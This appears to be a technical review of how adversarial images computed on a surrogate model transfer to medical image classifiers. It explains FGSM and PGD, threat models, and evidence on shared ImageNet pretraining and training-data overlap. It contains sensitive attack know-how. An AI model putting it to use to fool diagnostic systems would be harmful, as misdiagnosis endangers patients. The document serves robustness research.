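# How shared ImageNet weights and attacker knowledge affect adversarial transfer to medical image classifiers

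## How a substitute model is used to attack a medical classifier

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes a scan or photograph of part of the body and returns a score for the presence of disease. An adversarial attack adds a small, calculated change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, so that the network returns a wrong answer. Calculating this change usually requires the network's weights, the millions of numbers set during training, which outsiders rarely have. An attacker without the weights can train a second network, called the surrogate model, on the same task and use it to calculate the change. The attacker then submits the altered image to the real classifier, called the target model, in the hope that it fails as well. Transfer is the degree to which images altered to fool the surrogate also fool the target.

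An outside attacker may know that a hospital's classifier was developed from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The attacker may also know the classifier's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's layers, or have some of its training images. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) is the main controlled comparison of how much each of these helps an attacker, and it covers retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pathology slides.

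### How developers build the target

The standard way to build a medical classifier, according to *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), is to take an architecture designed for everyday photographs, load weights from training it on ImageNet, and then train it further on medical images. This further training is called fine-tuning, and a model built this way is called ImageNet-pretrained. A randomly initialized model may have the same layers, but its medical training starts from random weights. Developers replace the pretrained model's output layer with one that has an output for each diagnosis, because ImageNet's usual task has 1,000 categories and many medical tasks have only two.

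In a recent example, *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, Rahman and Bagci (2026) adapted networks pretrained on ImageNet to 5,300 X-rays of single teeth, each labelled healthy, decayed, crowned or root-treated. The networks were built for colour photographs, so they copied each grey image into three colour channels. They added a four-way output layer and trained only that layer for three passes through the data. They then also trained the last block of the network for up to fifteen more passes at a tenth of the learning rate. The layers below that block kept their ImageNet weights throughout.

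Other developers retrain a larger or smaller part of the network. *Transfer learning for medical image classification* (Kim, Cosa-Linan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 121 studies published up to the end of 2020. In 38 studies, the researchers froze all the image-processing layers and trained only a classifier on top. In 27 they updated every weight, and in 46 they compared several approaches.

The shortage of labelled medical images explains much of the habit of starting from ImageNet weights. Expert labels are expensive, and patient groups are often small. Most of the datasets reviewed by Kim and colleagues fell into the lowest bin of their size histogram, which covers 0 to 600. Raghu and colleagues wrote that medical datasets range from several thousand images to a couple of hundred thousand, compared with roughly a million in ImageNet. When they trained the common ResNet-50 architecture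 on only 5,000 retinal photographs, ImageNet weights raised its AUC (a measure of ranking quality, explained below) from 92.2% to 94.6%. With the full collection of around two hundred thousand, the gain shrank to 0.3 points.

Newer results suggest that pretraining can help even when the image collection is large. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, found that pretrained models beat randomly initialized ones by 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on four retinal tasks, two of which had more than 100,000 images. They mostly used transformers, a newer family of architectures, and measured accuracy, whereas Raghu and colleagues measured AUC. Their average for pretrained models also includes several with no randomly initialized counterpart. The size of the benefit therefore probably depends a good deal on the network and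 the metric.

ImageNet weights are widely used. Rahman and Bagci call them "the common default", and their main score fell from 0.979 to 0.937 when they used weights from chest X-rays in the same architecture instead. ImageNet weights matter to an attacker because they are public. Anyone can download a popular set, and an attacker who knows nothing about a particular hospital could still reasonably guess that its developers did so.

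### From surrogate to altered image

The attacker collects labelled images for the same diagnosis, chooses an architecture and starting weights, and trains a surrogate model. Because they have access to all the surrogate's weights, they can compute how changing each pixel of an image would affect the model's error. They then take the image they want the target to misclassify, along with its correct label, and alter the pixels to increase the surrogate's error. Finally, they submit the altered image to the target. They don't use the target before this step, so they can't check in advance whether the image will work.

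Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to compute the alteration, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel intensities, and x′ is the altered one. The surrogate has architecture f and weights θ, so f(x; θ) is its prediction for x. The correct label is y, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓ L contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1, or to 0 if the number is zero. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value, which papers often call an ℓ∞ limit.

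Suppose a pixel has an intensity of 0.30, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), and ε is 0.02. If the gradient of the surrogate's loss at that pixel is −0.004, darkening the pixel slightly would raise the loss. FGSM therefore subtracts ε, and the new intensity is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. A gradient of −4 would give the same result, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. On the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, this darkens the pixel by about two and a half levels.

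Such a small change to one pixel matters only because the attack also changes every other pixel, each in the direction that increases the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the attack changes each of n inputs by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by ε·m·n. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 inputs, so with ε = 0.02 the shift is about 15,700 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

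Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. It entered this literature through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which presents it as the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information. Its update is

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ; θ), y)))

where xᵢ is the image after i steps, x₀ is the original, and α is the step size. The clip function pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, because the best direction for a pixel can change once its neighbours have moved.

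Bortsova and colleagues used α = 0.01 and 20 steps, so the example pixel goes from 0.30 to 0.29 and then to 0.28. If the gradient is still negative at the third step, the update would give 0.27, and clipping returns it to 0.28. If the sign flips at the fourth step, the pixel goes back up to 0.29. After 20 steps it can be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.32, while FGSM would have moved it to one end of that range in a single step.

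Taking more steps makes an attack fit the surrogate better, but does not necessarily make it transfer better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on a ResNet-50 with everyday photographs. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and an iterative version of FGSM that closely resembles PGD fooled it on 99.6%. Against VGG-16, which has a different architecture, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of images and the iterative attack on only 36.5%. An attacker who tested only on the surrogate would therefore choose the iterative attack, even though FGSM transferred better. Given results like these, it makes sense that Bortsova and colleagues ran both FGSM and PGD and reported the average.

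Studies also differ in how much they let an attack change each pixel. Bortsova and colleagues set the limit at ε = 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale because it was the largest value at which the changes still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of medical image. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 of the 255 levels, about six times as much, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

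### Measuring the damage

Wang and colleagues measure the share of altered images that the target misclassifies. Much of the medical evidence instead uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a test set has five images, two diseased and three healthy, with these invented scores:

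| Image | Clean | Moderate attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Diseased B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Healthy C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Healthy D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Healthy E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Two diseased and three healthy images make six pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. On clean images, the classifier ranks every pair correctly except B and C, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Under the moderate attack, it ranks only the pair A and E correctly, and the AUC drops to 1/6, or 0.17. Retained AUC is the AUC under attack as a percentage of the clean AUC, here 20%. Under the strong attack, every healthy image scores higher than every diseased one, so the AUC and retained AUC are both 0.

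An attack can make a classifier perform worse than guessing because both formulas use the correct label y. The attacker knows this label for each image and pushes the score away from it, so diseased images score lower and healthy ones higher. Noise that only destroyed the useful information in the images would leave the AUC near 0.5. A retained AUC of 0% means that every diseased image scores below every healthy one, so reversing the scores would give a perfect classifier. Bortsova and colleagues report one such case, for a retinal condition, in which the average AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00.

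The retained AUC that corresponds to guessing depends on the classifier's clean AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is 60% of the clean value in the five-image example, 53% for a classifier with a clean AUC of 0.94, and 67% for one with a clean AUC of 0.75. A retained AUC of 60% is therefore slightly better than guessing for the 0.94 classifier but worse than guessing for the 0.75 classifier, which matters when comparing medical fields.

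The measure also assumes that the attacker alters every image in the test set, lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones. Suppose the attacker in the example had used the moderate attack on only the two diseased images. Three of the six pairs would still be ranked correctly and the AUC would be 0.5, although the two sick patients' scores would have fallen as far as before. AUC under attack is a good way to compare surrogates, but a poorer guide to what a fraud aimed at a few chosen patients would achieve.

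### What the attacker knows

Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker can read the target's weights, and black-box when they cannot. The black-box label covers attackers with very different amounts of knowledge about the target. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published transfer methods and found that most of the experiments trained the surrogate and target on overlapping data with the same list of classes. The attacker in those experiments therefore had access to the target's training data, despite supposedly knowing nothing about the target.

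For a medical classifier, it is more useful to consider each kind of attacker knowledge separately. Matched initialization means that the surrogate and target are both ImageNet-pretrained or both randomly initialized. The match can be closer with pretraining, because two pretrained models of the same architecture can start from identical weights, while two random starts use different random numbers. The surrogate may have the same architecture as the target or a different one. Data parity means that the two models trained on the same images. Data disparity means that they trained on different ones, which can range from images of other patients in the same public collection to scans from another country.

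An attacker can also gain indirect knowledge of the data by downloading a model. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, sorts them by the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Some attackers gather no images and use a surrogate that someone else has trained. The survey counts their quantity of data as zero but rates its quality by the data used to train the surrogate.

These kinds of knowledge combine, and Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, set out a scheme for the combinations. The name stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance. Balance is the proportion of training images in each class, which developers often change on purpose, by adding artificial examples of a rare class or dropping examples of a common one. Each of the three either matches between attacker and target or does not, and that gives eight cases:

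| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same |
| C2 | same | same | different |
| C3 | same | different | same |
| C4 | same | different | different |
| C5 | different | same | same |
| C6 | different | same | different |
| C7 | different | different | same |
| C8 | different | different | different |

An attacker can easily reach C1 if the developer uses a public chest X-ray collection and a popular architecture without changing either. If the developer trains the same architecture on private scans, the attacker is in C5 or C6. Alecci and colleagues point out that real attackers do not know which case they are in unless they have white-box access. They can choose their own data and design, but they need more information about the target to know whether those choices match it.

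The scheme does not include starting weights as a factor. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned all their models, from the AlexNet, ResNet and VGG families, and did not vary the starting weights. For simplicity, they also treat C1 as the white-box case, in which the attacker can read the target's weights. Yet two networks with the same dataset, architecture and class balance can end up with quite different weights if each started from its own random numbers. If both started from the same ImageNet file, their initial weights were identical except in the new output layer. The eight cases cannot be used to determine whether that difference matters for transfer. Testing it would require running each case with four combinations of starting weights: both models pretrained, both random, only the substitute pretrained, and only the target pretrained.

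### The rules of the attack

Attack results mean little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Bortsova and colleagues give one explicitly, and most of the evidence on medical transfer fits it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same threat model for medical images, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) does so for transfer more generally.

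Under these rules, the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the image. This excludes two other families of black-box attack, in which the attacker submits many trial images to the target and adjusts them using either the scores or the labels it returns. A company that lets the public upload images to its classifier faces those attacks too, and transfer experiments do not measure that risk.

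The attacker can change only the input image once the trained classifier is in use, and cannot tamper with its training data or weights. Bortsova and colleagues also assume that the altered image goes directly into the network, so their results do not account for any compression or rescaling that hospital software might apply first.

The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. This doesn't limit the attacker when a classifier only decides whether a patient's diabetic eye disease needs referral, because there is only one wrong answer. But when a classifier checks chest X-rays for 14 possible findings, the attacker gives up control over which wrong answer it gives. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that attackers could include healthcare providers and insurers who already manipulate diagnostic codes to affect reimbursement. These attackers would presumably want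 a particular diagnosis, which requires a targeted attack. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for a targeted attack and 10 for an untargeted one.

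## The case that shared ImageNet weights drive transfer

On this view, classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights share weaknesses because they share a starting point. An attacker who builds a surrogate from public weights would then reproduce many of the target's weaknesses without knowing much else about it. In an early paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues suggested that transferable attacks could be easier to build against medical systems because nearly all of the most successful systems came from a small set of pretrained ImageNet models. Their results fit the idea, but neither they nor the other two groups discussed here who measured medical transfer in 2018 could test it.

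### The first measurements

Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for each of three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease that needs referral, using retinal photographs; detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays; and telling melanoma from benign lesions in skin images. For each task they independently trained a second ResNet-50, computed a PGD attack on it, and tested the original model on the altered images. The original model's AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.002 on retinal images, from 0.937 to 0.014 on chest X-rays, and from 0.858 to 0.071 on skin images. With full access to the target's weights, the same attack reduced all three AUCs to 0.000, so attacking through a surrogate worked nearly as well.

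The skin classifier still labelled 37.9% of the altered images correctly despite an AUC of 0.071. This is possible because accuracy depends on a cut-off score, while AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. An attack can raise a benign lesion's score above those of the melanomas but leave it below the cut-off, so the classifier still labels the lesion benign.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried covering part of the image with a visible patch. Patches computed on the surrogate brought the target's AUC to 0.004 or lower in all three tasks. As a control, they cut patches from the real images that the model had scored most confidently for the wrong diagnosis. The control patches left AUCs between 0.48 and 0.83, so covering part of the image cannot by itself explain the near-total reversal.

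Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) also studied skin images, in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, and varied the architecture. They fine-tuned InceptionV3, InceptionV4 and the much smaller MobileNet, all from ImageNet weights, on 1,300 images in ten diagnostic classes. FGSM images computed on InceptionV4 cut MobileNet's accuracy from 80.0% to 27.5%, and those computed on MobileNet cut InceptionV4's from 81.0% to 45.1%. InceptionV3's accuracy fell less, from 71.0% to about 55%, under attack from either of the other models.

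Two other attacks hardly transferred. DeepFool, which seeks a small change that moves an image to the surrogate's nearest decision boundary, left InceptionV4 and MobileNet with accuracies of about 70% or more when the surrogate had a different architecture. An attack that changes only the most influential pixels transferred about as poorly. A change just large enough to fool one network probably leaves little margin for fooling another with a different boundary.

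The third group, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), trained Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large from random weights to separate X-rays showing any disease from those showing none (*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*). They then attacked each network with adversarial images computed on the other. FGSM lowered the AUC of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 0.75 to 0.44 and that of NASNet-Large from 0.77 to 0.52. PGD lowered them to 0.41 and 0.49. They tested on only 200 images, which gives an AUC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the AUCs under attack are hard to tell apart from guessing. The drops still show that attacks can transfer between medical classifiers that were never trained on ImageNet.

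The two chest studies are a poor test of the effect of pretraining, although both drew their X-rays from the same public collection, ChestX-Ray14. Transferred attacks resulted in an AUC of 0.014 between Finlayson and colleagues' pretrained networks and 0.41 to 0.52 between Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' randomly initialized ones, but the studies also differed in other ways. Finlayson and colleagues' two networks had the same architecture, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' did not. Finlayson and colleagues' networks were also trained to detect a single condition and started from a much higher clean AUC. Their attack allowed a fixed budget of change to each image, whereas Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' software searched for the smallest change that fooled the surrogate. Any of these differences could have produced much of the gap.

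Bortsova and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem with each study. All three gave the target and surrogate the same type of initialization and the same training images. When both networks in every pair are pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same patients, strong transfer could come from either the shared pretraining or the shared patients. Separating the two requires testing some pairs with a different initialization and everything else unchanged.

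### The controlled comparison

Bortsova and colleagues built such pairs in three medical fields. For retinal photographs, they used 88,702 images from a diabetic retinopathy competition on Kaggle and trained networks to decide whether the disease was advanced enough for referral. For radiology, they used the 112,120 frontal X-rays of ChestX-Ray14, with outputs for 14 findings and one for "no finding", and averaged the AUC over the outputs. For pathology, they used PatchCamelyon, which contains 327,680 small patches cut from slides of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer metastases at the centre.

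They set aside test images and split the rest of each collection into two halves, with no patient in both. Every network in the pretraining experiment trained on the same half, which contained 39,030 retinal images, 43,657 X-rays and 147,456 pathology patches. All the networks used the same optimizer and loss, and trained until they stopped improving on validation images.

Bortsova and colleagues used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which other researchers had already used successfully in these fields. They trained four versions of each architecture on every dataset, two from ImageNet weights and two from random weights, so one network in each pair can be the target and the other the surrogate. The eight networks per dataset cover every combination of same or different architecture with pretrained or random starting weights for the target and the surrogate.

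To choose the perturbation budget, they tried six values of ε from 0.01 to 0.06. The first authors compared original and altered images side by side, and they also computed the structural similarity index, which measures visual likeness and equals 1 for identical images. At the value they chose, 0.02, FGSM gave an average index of 0.92 on retinal images and 0.95 on chest X-rays. Although the index was higher for the X-rays, they found the changes easiest to see on those images. They thought a blinded test with medical experts would be the best way to judge visibility, but did not run one.

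Raising the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.02 made the attacks stronger. Under FGSM, the retinal AUC dropped from 0.56 to 0.44 and the chest AUC from 0.61 to 0.55. Bortsova and colleagues did all of this tuning on randomly initialized networks, so they cannot have picked a budget that happened to suit the pretrained pairs.

A control experiment on the same networks tested whether the attacks lowered the AUC simply by degrading the image, in which case the surrogate's gradients would be irrelevant. The control randomly shuffled the finished perturbation's values among the pixels, which preserved the amount of change but removed its pattern. At the chosen budget of ε = 0.02, the shuffled noise lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.85 and left the chest AUC at 0.75. It lowered the AUC substantially only at larger budgets, and mainly for FGSM on retinal images, where the AUC fell to 0.73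 at ε = 0.06. At the chosen budget, then, the attack's effect depends far more on the position of each change than on its size.

### Results on retinal images and chest X-rays

Attacks between pretrained networks did much more damage than attacks between randomly initialized ones. Each AUC under attack in the table below is the average of four results, one for each combination of two target architectures and two attack methods. The ranges come from the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues, which lists every pair separately.

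| Images | Architectures of target and surrogate | AUC, both pretrained (range) | AUC, both random (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | No attack | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Retina | Same | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) | 0.44 (0.29–0.53) |
| Retina | Different | 0.24 (0.16–0.32) | 0.55 (0.50–0.61) |
| Chest | No attack | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Chest | Same | 0.31 (0.28–0.34) | 0.48 (0.41–0.56) |
| Chest | Different | 0.50 (0.47–0.56) | 0.64 (0.60–0.70) |

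The pretrained networks were better classifiers before the attack, so they had more AUC to lose, and they lost more. On retinal images with the same architecture, the pretrained targets lost 0.94 of AUC and the randomly initialized ones lost 0.42. On chest X-rays, the losses were 0.47 and 0.27. The pretrained targets also did worse on retained AUC, which adjusts for the starting point. They retained 0% on retinal images, compared with 51% for the randomly initialized targets, and 40% on chest X-rays, compared with 64%.

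The ranges matter because Bortsova and colleagues give no error bars. The range for pretrained pairs does not overlap the range for random pairs in any of the four comparisons. Matching the results by target architecture, surrogate architecture and attack gives eight comparisons per dataset, and the pretrained pair has the lower AUC in all sixteen. The smallest gap is 0.07, for PGD between two Inception-v3 networks on chest X-rays. These comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same sixteen trained networks, but a result that depended on one unusual network would be unlikely to be this consistent.

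The most striking evidence that ImageNet drives transfer comes from the rows with different architectures. An Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121 have different layers and cannot load the same weight file, so at most they share pretraining on ImageNet. When both the surrogate and the target were pretrained, attacks across these architectures lowered the retinal AUC to 0.24. When the two networks had the same architecture but started from random weights, attacks lowered it only to 0.44. On chest X-rays, the two setups gave similar AUCs, at 0.50 and 0.48 respectively.

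Bortsova and colleagues ran the shuffled-noise control only on random networks, so it does not show whether pretrained networks are more sensitive to noise of any kind. Most of the results rule out such sensitivity as the main explanation, because AUCs such as 0.00, 0.24 and 0.31 are far below the 0.5 that noise alone would tend to produce. It is harder to rule out for the chest result with different architectures, where the pretrained AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. Even there, the sensitivity would have to be large to matter, because the shuffled noise had no measurable effect on the random networks.

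In both fields, the attacks did less damage when only one of the two networks had started from ImageNet weights than when both had, so pretraining the target alone did not produce the effect either.

### Does transfer grow with the benefit of pretraining?

If fine-tuned networks inherit their weaknesses from ImageNet, pretraining should increase transfer most where the networks rely most on what they learned there. Bortsova and colleagues found that "the larger the performance gain using pre-training, the larger the transferability". Pretraining raised clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal images and by 0.03 on chest X-rays. For attacks between networks of the same architecture, it lowered retained AUC by 51 and 24 percentage points, respectively. On pathology patches, pretraining did not improve clean AUC, and it reduced transfer.

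Developers could use such a relationship to estimate their exposure without running any attack, by comparing pretrained and randomly initialized versions of their own classifier. But the evidence comes from only three datasets, which would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if the size of the gain from pretraining were unrelated to transfer.

Other differences between the datasets could also produce the same ordering. The pathology networks had more than three times as many training images as the others. Pretraining tends to help less when training data is plentiful, as Raghu and colleagues found on retinal photographs, and the amount of data might also affect how well attacks transfer, independently of pretraining. The three fields also differ in image size, colour and number of diagnoses.

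The supplement gives clean AUCs for each architecture. For both retinal and chest images, the architecture that gained more from ImageNet pretraining also had the larger drop in AUC under attack when the surrogate shared that pretraining. On retinal images, pretraining raised clean AUC by 0.09 for DenseNet-121 and 0.07 for Inception-v3. Under attack from a surrogate of the same architecture, AUC was about 0.49 lower for pretrained than for randomly initialized DenseNet-121 pairs, and 0.40 lower for Inception-v3 pairs. On chest images, DenseNet-121 gained 0.03 and Inception-v3 gained 0.01, and the differences under attack were about 0.26 and 0.09. This mildly supports the claim, but the chest gains are barely larger than the rounding in the table, and the pattern does not hold for pathology.

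A better test would keep the task fixed and vary the benefit of pretraining, with many trained networks at each level. Until someone runs that test, the relationship is little more than a reasonable hypothesis suggested by the data.

### How far the comparison reaches

The main weakness of the retinal and chest results is the small number of trained networks. For example, there is only one pair of pretrained DenseNet-121 networks for chest X-rays, so its FGSM and PGD results both depend on the same two training runs. The test sets are large, with 10,644 retinal images and 25,596 X-rays, so chance in the choice of test images can explain little of the gap between pretrained and randomly initialized pairs. But networks that differ only in their random seeds can end up with different weaknesses, and one pair can't show how much they vary. This matters little for the retinal results, where the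 gap is very large, but more for Inception-v3 on chest X-rays, where the average gap is 0.09.

The shared training half also limits how far the comparison applies to a real attacker. Bortsova and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining only when the surrogate had learned from the same images as the target, apart from a further test on targets trained with little data. An outside attacker will often have different images. Pretraining could matter more then, because it may be all the two networks have in common. It could also matter less, if ImageNet pretraining leads to similar weaknesses only when the later training is also the same.

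They did not study skin images. Finlayson et al. and Paschali et al. both found substantial transfer between pretrained skin classifiers, but neither group trained a randomly initialised pair for comparison, so it is unknown how much of that transfer came from the ImageNet weights. The two architectures also limit the finding. Both are convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas many newer medical classifiers are transformers.

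### Later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on medical images. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) could be mistaken for a repeat because it reproduces two of the 2021 figures and paraphrases the accompanying text, but it is a review and reports no new experiments. It also incorrectly states that having the same or different architectures had no effect on the results. Bortsova and colleagues had written only that the effects of pretraining held similarly in both situations. Architecture did matter in their retinal results, where the AUC was 0.00 with the same architecture and 0.24 with different ones.

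Newer experiments on medical images leave out the randomly initialized networks that the comparison needs. Curl and colleagues ran seven attacks on seven networks with skin, retinal, pathology and chest images, but all seven used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning on the medical images. Their success rates therefore describe ImageNet networks applied to medical images, and cannot show what fine-tuning preserves or removes.

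*S4ST* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, includes a small chest X-ray test that comes closer. The surrogate was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, and the attack altered 467 X-rays without an enlarged heart so that the targets would classify them as showing one. One target, a ResNet-50, was also pretrained on ImageNet. The other three, a DenseNet-121 and two transformers, were pretrained on chest X-rays. The attack lowered the AUC of targets with different pretraining data, so a common ImageNet origin is not necessary for transfer. The test cannot show how much a common origin adds, because the only target with ImageNet weights had a different architecture from the surrogate, and the only target with the same architecture had different pretraining. The test set also contained only 33 X-rays that actually showed an enlarged heart.

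Evidence from outside medicine supports the view more strongly. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained to classify everyday pictures such as pets, flowers and cars. Using a network trained only on ImageNet, they computed a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. They then added it to the images given to the networks under study. It clearly reduced the accuracy of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights but had only a trivial effect on those trained from scratch. Because they computed the pattern before any fine-tuning, the weakness it exploited must have been present in the ImageNet network and survived the later training.

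Zhang and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses to the same images. On most of their datasets, the fine-tuned network resembled the original ImageNet network more than it resembled one trained from scratch on the same task. This fits the argument from common origins. However, their tasks used everyday photographs, which are much closer to ImageNet than X-rays are, so a network may have to change more to read X-rays.

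The later study closest in design to the 2021 one tested deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as authentic or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures (three of them transformers), five training sets and two kinds of pretraining. Half started from ImageNet weights and half from face-recognition weights. They used every detector as a surrogate against every other, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs for each of two attacks.

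Simple averages over so many pairs can mislead, because pairs that share their pretraining may also differ from the others in other respects. Mamede and colleagues therefore fixed the surrogate's architecture and training set, did the same for the target, and compared pairs with the same kind of pretraining to pairs with different kinds. They repeated this for all 870 possible combinations and averaged the differences, which isolates the effect of shared pretraining.

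Mamede and colleagues measured success as the share of manipulated images that the target had correctly flagged before the attack and accepted as authentic after it. Shared pretraining raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods. It raised the rate by 21.3 points under their other attack, which optimizes the altered image to keep working after small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Shared pretraining had the largest effect of any factor they tested under this second attack, but a shared architecture had a considerably larger effect under AutoAttack. They concluded that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a network inherits from pretraining.

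This is good evidence that a common pretraining source helps attacks transfer, and it comes from far more networks than Bortsova and colleagues used, including transformers. The comparison is slightly different, though. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared ImageNet weights with pairs in which one started from ImageNet weights and the other from face recognition weights, whereas the 2021 study compared a pair of pretrained networks with a pair that started from random weights. None of the 60 detectors started from random weights, and Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

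## The case that access to the training images matters as much

A hospital can publish its classifier's architecture and start from public weights but keep its patients' scans private. On this view, the private scans still protect the classifier because a surrogate trained on other images has partly different weaknesses. Bortsova and colleagues argue that systems built on private data are less susceptible to attacks by outsiders than otherwise similar systems built on public data. In the pretrained retinal and chest pairs, both models were trained on the same images, so these pairs represent an attacker who already has the hospital's data.

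### Early evidence from handwritten digits

The idea goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained a small network on each half and a larger network on the first half only. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would fool one network, then tested the altered image on the other two.

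The clearest comparison uses the larger network as the surrogate, because its two targets had the same architecture but trained on different halves of the training data. With the smallest possible changes, the targets' errors were 6.3% and 5.1%, compared with about 2% on clean images, so few of the attacks transferred to either. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes by roughly two thirds, the error rose to 96% on the target trained on the same half as the surrogate, but only to 22% on the other.

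Sharing images mattered more than sharing an architecture in one of their tests. Enlarged changes computed on the small network trained on the first half of the images fooled the larger network trained on the same half 98% of the time. They fooled the small network of the same design trained on the second half 43% of the time. But the test had no second small network trained on the first half, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new images and how much from a new random start. The networks were also very simple, with no convolutional layers.

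Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, listed knowledge of the training images separately when describing an attacker. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST. An attacker with the target's weights could produce a chosen wrong answer in 80% of attempts. An attacker who had only 70% of the training images, and had to train a surrogate on them, succeeded in 18% of attempts, although the same adversarial images worked on the surrogate 93% of the time. Some of the drop from 80% to 18% would probably have occurred even with all the training images, because the stronger attacker also had the weights.

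### Splitting the medical collections by patient

Bortsova and colleagues studied the question in medical images, using the retinal, chest and pathology collections from their pretraining experiment. They split the images in half by patient, calling the half used in that experiment d1 and the other half d2. Images of one person tend to look alike, so a patient with images in both halves would have given the surrogate some of the target's data. They also drew two smaller sets by patient, half of d2 to train a surrogate on less data and a tenth of d1 to train a target on less data.

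| Set | Retina | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 39,030 | 43,657 | 147,456 |
| d2 | 39,028 | 42,867 | 147,456 |
| Half of d2 | 19,514 | 23,666 | 73,728 |
| A tenth of d1 | 3,906 | 3,989 | 14,892 |

Both halves come from the same source, with the same equipment and labelling, so an attacker with another hospital's scans would face a larger difference.

In the main experiment, every target trained on d1, and separate surrogates on d1, d2 or half of d2. All networks started from random weights. The table shows the target's AUC when the surrogate had the same architecture, averaged over the two architectures and the two attacks, with retained AUC in brackets.

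| Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| d1, the target's own images | 0.44 (51%) | 0.48 (64%) | 0.41 (47%) |
| d2, other patients | 0.56 (65%) | 0.56 (75%) | 0.67 (77%) |
| Half of d2 | 0.75 (88%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.65 (75%) |

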